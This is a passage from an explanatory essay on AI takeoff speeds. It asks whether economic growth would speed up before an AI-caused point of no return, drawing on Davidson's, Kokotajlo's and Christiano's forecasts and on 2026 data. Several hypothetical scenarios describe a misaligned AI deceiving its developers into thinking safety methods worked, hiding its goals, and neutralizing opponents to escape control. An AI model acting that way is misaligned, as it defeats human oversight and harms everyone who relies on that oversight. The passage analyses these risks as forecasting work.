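Tom Davidson, who wrote a draft report on takeoff speeds for the foundation Open Philanthropy, chose a measure that doesn't require dating the PONR. He asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily do 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of them. This measures what AI can do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.

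His estimate starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Davidson's best guess was that AI able to do every task would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do a fifth of them. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then

years of takeoff = log(10,000) / log(g)

He thought g would probably be above 5 and could reach 100. The takeoff would last 5.7 years at the lower figure and 2 years at the higher one. Assuming that human-level AI arrives by 2100, he gave these probabilities:

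| Tasks counted | Under 1 year | Under 3 years | Under 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cognitive tasks in the economy | 25% | 50% | 80% |
| Tasks in AI research and development | 10% | 30% | 70% |

The takeoff looks slower in the second row because he expected AI to automate AI research before the wider economy, so the measured period starts earlier. Both versions are difficult to apply because somebody has to judge what AI "could readily" do. To show that the AI of the time was far from the 20 percent mark, Davidson pointed out that its economic impact was below $100 billion a year. Although the measure avoids growth statistics in principle, in practice he still used economic evidence to judge where AI stood.

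Kokotajlo's own group now prefers to track how much AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, used this coding speed-up to predict the arrival of an "automated coder". That is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The simple version of their method assumes that the speed-up, minus one, keeps doubling at a steady rate:

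speed-up after t months = 1 + (speed-up now − 1) × 2^(t/d)

In August 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2, a doubling time d of 5 months, and an automated coder at a speed-up of 20. The quantity that doubles is the speed-up minus 1, so it must rise from 1 to 19. That takes about 21 months, which puts the automated coder around May 2028.

The forecast's inputs are uncertain. Anthropic's staff reported that their coding speed-up had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The group lengthened this to 3.5 months because one recent model was unusually far ahead of the trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it further in deference to other researchers. A METR study had found a speed-up of 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2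 instead of 2 delays the automated coder by about a year. That delay is fairly small given how much the estimates of the current speed-up differ, which shows how much the forecast relies on the doubling continuing.

In November the group added evidence about the pace of AI progress as a whole. METR had measured progress at Anthropic at 1.9 times its former pace. If AI was responsible for 80 percent of that increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level, the figure that Lifland and colleagues used. They concluded that an AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. Their simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028, with the latest date based on employees' reports of how much AI helped them.

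METR's measurement is sensitive to assumptions about how difficult the tests are. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that when METR varied these assumptions, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace. The low end would mean hardly any acceleration.

If the group's reading is right, even specialists partly failed the foreseeability test. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo's version of the group's model, which was the most aggressive version, put the probability of AI speeding up progress this much by November below 4 percent.

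## Whether economic growth would speed up before it is too late

In his December 2020 post, Kokotajlo argued that the point of no return could well come before economic growth was noticeably faster than usual. People who can't tell when that point will come therefore may not be able to rely on faster growth as a warning. In the comments, Kokotajlo explained that by noticeably faster growth he meant something like 9 percent a year or more.

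### Two effects with separate delays

The argument starts from cause and effect. Kokotajlo thought that only AI was likely to speed up world growth in the next twenty years or so, since he did not expect fusion power, space mining or 3D printing to do it. Growth will therefore speed up some time after AI gains the necessary capabilities. A PONR caused by AI will also come some time after AI gains the capabilities for it, but these may be different capabilities, and the delay may be longer or shorter:

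date growth speeds up = date of economically useful AI + time to deploy it

date of the PONR = date of dangerous AI + time for it to do its damage

Suppose that AI good enough to transform the economy arrives in 2030 and takes five years to spread, while AI that can cause a PONR arrives in 2032 and takes one year to do so. The PONR then comes in 2033, two years before growth speeds up, even though the economically transformative AI arrived first.

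Kokotajlo thought that anyone who expects the two dates to fall close together bears the burden of showing that the capabilities and the delays match, or that their differences cancel out. This seems right, but it only supports uncertainty about which comes first, and he agreed that the PONR might come years after growth sped up. In a later review he wrote that the PONR would probably come first. To support that, he needed reasons to think that dangerous capabilities arrive earlier or act faster.

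He also argued that if all the strategically important skills arrive together, growth will speed up only shortly after the PONR, which is too late to help. If they arrive separately, he said, the economically useful ones could come before or after the dangerous ones. But this leaves out the case Christiano thought most likely, in which the skills arrive together and AI is then mediocre at all of them for several years. Kokotajlo did mention a stage at which AI can do everything "badly and expensively", but the two men disagreed about how long it would last and how much money AI would make during it.

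### How people could lose their influence first

New capabilities tend to appear first in AIs that are very expensive to run. To automate much of the economy, AI has to be cheaper than the workers it replaces. But a political faction might pay a million dollars a day for one brilliant AI strategist, and Kokotajlo imagined such an AI becoming the real power in the faction. Economic change may also take longer than political change, because companies have to design and test products and robots, build factories and compete with established firms. Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, though Kokotajlo admitted that wars often last longer.

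A misaligned AI might not have to take power. It could just make sure that nobody stopped it, since its position would then improve with time. In 2020 Kokotajlo described the people who would oppose such an AI as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos" who wrote blog posts. If the method meant to make the AI safe had failed, the AI would only have to convince the people in charge that the method had worked and that the critics were paranoid. Many respected people would already be telling them so. The critics are harder to dismiss now that many employees of AI companies have joined them, but an AI that only had to seem safe to its own developer would face far fewer critics.

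Growth could also stay normal if the superpowers, in a kind of cold war, kept their best AI research off the market. Christiano gave this about a 5 percent chance in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session he held in 2021. He thought a country that held back its technology would need a very large lead to stay ahead of one that used its own to grow. Another participant replied that a smaller lead could be enough if money bought little progress, for example because the best researchers were committed to their projects and nobody would sell chips. A smaller lead could also be enough if using a technology showed rivals how it worked.

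Yudkowsky suggested another possibility, which Kokotajlo later added to his post. Regulation might keep AI from transforming the economy until AI was powerful enough to get around the rules. This challenges Christiano's argument about profit, because a mediocre AI can't make much money or much difference to growth if the law keeps it out of most industries.

Christiano gave rough probabilities for several such possibilities, which he said he had made up on the spot:

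| Possibility | Christiano's estimate |
|---|---|
| Takeoff is fast by his doubling test | 25% |
| AI lets a small group take over the world before it speeds up growth | 10% |
| Many people gain the ability to make weapons of mass destruction before growth speeds up | 5% |
| The leading projects hoard their technology and stay ahead | 5% |
| At some point before growth speeds up, AI makes influential people's beliefs worse on balance | 50% |

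These figures can't be added up to give the chance that the PONR comes first, because the possibilities overlap and influential people could hold worse beliefs without having lost control of the future. Christiano accepted that the PONR could come before significant economic acceleration, but he thought this less likely than Kokotajlo did, and not very likely on any reasonable definition. If people could somehow create unprecedented political will, he thought growth would most likely pass 100 percent a year before it was too late.

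### When the doubling test gives the wrong answer

Kokotajlo then described two futures in which his own five-condition definition of a slow takeoff and Christiano's doubling test give opposite results.

In one scenario, new technology takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. Weaker AIs are already very profitable, there have been plenty of warning shots, and many different projects are competing. Everyone is alarmed by the time somebody builds an AGI that hides its real goals. The AGI only has to neutralize its opponents, so the point of no return comes while companies are still rolling out the robots and self-driving cars developed a few years earlier. Research then speeds up so much that growth goes from 3 percent a year to 300 percent without stopping at 30 percent. This takeoff is fast by the doubling test but slow by Kokotajlo's definition.

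In the other scenario, a government partners with a leading technology company and requisitions the country's major computing centers. They scale up existing designs and create a human-level AGI that costs $10,000 per hour of thought, or $20 million for a working year of 2,000 hours. It is worse than people at handling objects but better at science and at predicting human behavior, and it soon neutralizes its opponents. The economy changes more gradually because the AGI is expensive, computing power is scarce, and the AGI's owners restrict what it may do. World output doubles over four years before it doubles in one, so this takeoff is slow by the doubling test, but people have little warning while they can still act.

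Both stories are coherent, which is enough to show that the doubling test can mislead, but not how often it would. Kokotajlo guessed that the test and his conditions were correlated, though not very strongly. The first story also includes an earlier economic warning. If weaker AIs are as profitable as it supposes, the share prices of AI companies should rise long before world growth speeds up. When a reader suggested watching those prices, Kokotajlo agreed that they were a significantly better measure than world output, though still not a great one.

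### European conquest before the Industrial Revolution

Kokotajlo used European expansion as a precedent. By 1700, European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, dominated the oceans, and held ports and forts along the coasts of Africa and Asia. It had been unclear in the year 1000 whether Western cultures, Eastern cultures or neither would dominate the world, but by 1700 it was fairly clear, and people outside Europe could do little to change it. Yet world output still seemed to be on the trend it had followed since antiquity, and growth did not really pick up until about 1850. He argued that if AI is like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster, something like the colonial conquests should happen before growth noticeably accelerates.

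Christiano answered that growth was already unusually fast by 1700, especially in Europe. He used population estimates, which are a reasonable stand-in for output in this period because income per person changed slowly. They give these annual growth rates:

| Period | United Kingdom | Spain | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000–1500 | 0.14% | 0.11% | 0.09% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.39% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.76% | 0.28% | 0.41% |

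Even 0.14 percent a year was fast at the time. At that rate, growth from 5000 BC to AD 1000 would have been about 4,000-fold, while the usual estimates are nearer 50-fold. In Christiano's modern version of the story, US output might double in 15 years and then again in 7, and an observer might recognize a new era only at the end of the second doubling. Christiano wouldn't find that surprising, and he wasn't sure that he and Kokotajlo really disagreed.

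Kokotajlo agreed that output in the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since growth should speed up there first. He noted that world output had grown faster than 0.14 percent a year in several earlier centuries, but conceded that sustaining that rate for 500 years was more impressive. He now thought the Industrial Revolution gave less support to the idea that a point of no return could come well before growth accelerates, though he still found the idea plausible.

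The Spanish figures support Kokotajlo's argument more than the British ones do. Spain's population grew only slightly faster between 1500 and 1700, during and after its conquests in the Americas, than it had before. Christiano thought Spanish growth was already fast by the standards of earlier history, but there was no sharp acceleration to serve as a warning. The case shows that a country can conquer an empire without first booming at home. It is much weaker evidence about AI, and Kokotajlo warned against relying heavily on such analogies.

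### How quickly AI would reach the economy

Much of the disagreement is about how long AI takes to affect the economy. When Kokotajlo talked to Christiano about the post, Christiano still expected growth to speed up before the PONR. He gave examples of how companies could develop AI products much faster than earlier products. They could then deploy each generation of AI and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better one arrived. Kokotajlo found this helpful but did not change his position much.

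Matthew Barnett, who had criticized Kokotajlo's account of the conquistadors, supported him on this point. He quoted a textbook by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt on technologies with very broad uses, such as the steam engine, the electric dynamo and the computer. Such technologies raise productivity in the long run, but companies first have to reorganize around them, which is costly, so output and productivity may fall at first. Kokotajlo called this an excellent point. The point suggests that growth could be a particularly poor guide in the early years, when a warning would be most useful.

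John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that growth statistics can give little weight to goods that have become very cheap, however much more of them people use. This happens when statisticians remove the effect of inflation by valuing the output of different years at recent prices. Suppose people spend $90 on haircuts and $10 on computing. Computing then becomes 99 percent cheaper and they buy 100 times as much, so they still spend $10 on it. Output has risen from $100 to $1,090 at the old prices, but only from $90.10 to $100, or 11 percent, at the new ones. Since 1996 the official US figures have used prices that change from year to year. If computing became cheaper gradually, with its share of spending unchanged, total growth by that method would be about 58 percent.

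Wentworth concluded that GDP would still look smooth after a massive jump in AI. This is persuasive if AI makes some things abundant while people keep spending most of their money on other things. It is less persuasive if AI can also provide those other things, such as haircuts, because then the output of nearly everything could rise.

### What ordinary growth implied in 2021

In November 2021 Kokotajlo described what Christiano's view would mean if AGI arrived in 2030. World output would have to double in 2029, after doubling over 2025–2028, and growth should probably have been speeding up by the time he wrote, but it wasn't. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that if AGI arrived within ten years, takeoff would probably be fast.

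It was therefore hard to believe in both early AGI and a slow takeoff. Christiano and Cotra mostly responded by expecting AGI later, and Kokotajlo mostly by expecting a fast takeoff. An example with invented numbers shows how the same evidence could push them in different directions. Suppose two forecasters start with the probabilities below, treat the two questions as independent, and then rule out early AGI with a slow takeoff:

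| | Early AGI, before and after | Fast takeoff, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster who doubts early AGI | 30% → 10% | 25% → 32% |
| Forecaster who expects early AGI | 70% → 58% | 60% → 83% |

Both shift toward later AGI and a faster takeoff, but the first shifts mainly on when AGI arrives and the second mainly on how fast takeoff is.

The real disagreement stemmed from a question about how much more computing power developers would need to build TAI using the ideas of the time, which Cotra had estimated. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than Christiano did that a millionfold increase or less would be enough. If he was right, investors were overlooking an enormous opportunity, but Christiano's argument about profit assumes that they won't overlook one.

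After OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 in December 2024, Kokotajlo wrote that he still expected a fast takeoff by Christiano's test. A slow takeoff would require AI short of superintelligence to be in wide use long enough to double the economy. If superintelligence was only a few years away, there was little time for that.

### Growth and AI progress in late 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Axios, November 2026). Output would take more than 16 years to double at that rate. The government had revised its estimate upward partly because of business investment driven by the AI build-out. Building a data center adds to GDP even if its AI never makes anyone more productive.

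Output per hour of work is a more direct measure of what AI contributes. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (November 2026) reports in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent...* that it rose 2.1 percent from a year earlier, a growth rate at the low end of the range for the past two years. This fits Barnett's point that a major new technology may not raise productivity at first, but it would also fit a technology that never raised productivity much.

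AI can speed up programming much more than it increases the output of finished software. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports that Demirer, Musolff and Yang found AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent. Downloads did not rise to match. Software needs no factories, so Christiano's short product cycles should have appeared there early. The study is evidence against them so far, though better AI might also speed up the work that now holds back releases.

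AI research looks very different. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human researchers would arrive in 2027. This was a sharp change. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo, who expected such AI soonest of the group, gave only a 50 percent chance of its arriving before 2029. The group now also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. They estimated that the speed-up due to AI was five months ahead of the one in their "AI 2027" scenario. They did not think companies were on track to align AI that could replace their researchers, and they called for a pause or a substantial slowdown.

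They published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors, though they thought any errors were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions. They had no firm explanation for why their earlier model had failed to predict so large a speed-up.

If the forecast is right, a takeoff that is slow by Christiano's test would need an extraordinary boom very soon or a long delay. If the first one-year doubling of world output began in January 2029, output would have to double over 2025–2028. If it grew about 3 percent a year in 2025 and 2026, it would then have to grow about 37 percent a year in 2027 and 2028. If robots and factories take longer to build, the first one-year doubling might not begin until 2033. Output could then double over 2029–2032 by growing 19 percent a year, and the takeoff would count as slow. But superhuman AI would already have existed for several years, so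 the boom might come too late to serve as a warning.

Ordinary growth in 2026 is therefore good evidence against the idea that superhuman AI is about a year away and will arrive after years of rapid growth. But it is weak evidence about whether superhuman AI will arrive in 2027 or 2050, because someone who expects a fast takeoff next year and someone who expects AGI decades from now would both predict ordinary growth today.

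In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on what AI can do. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they don't assume this will end in superintelligence. On their view, modest productivity growth alongside rapid technical progress would not be surprising.

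Kokotajlo also assumed slow adoption in the first of his two futures. He thought AI could do irreversible damage without wide adoption, through a single company or political faction. Figures for the whole economy can't show whether he was right about that. Judging by its staff's reports, adoption inside Anthropic has already been fast.
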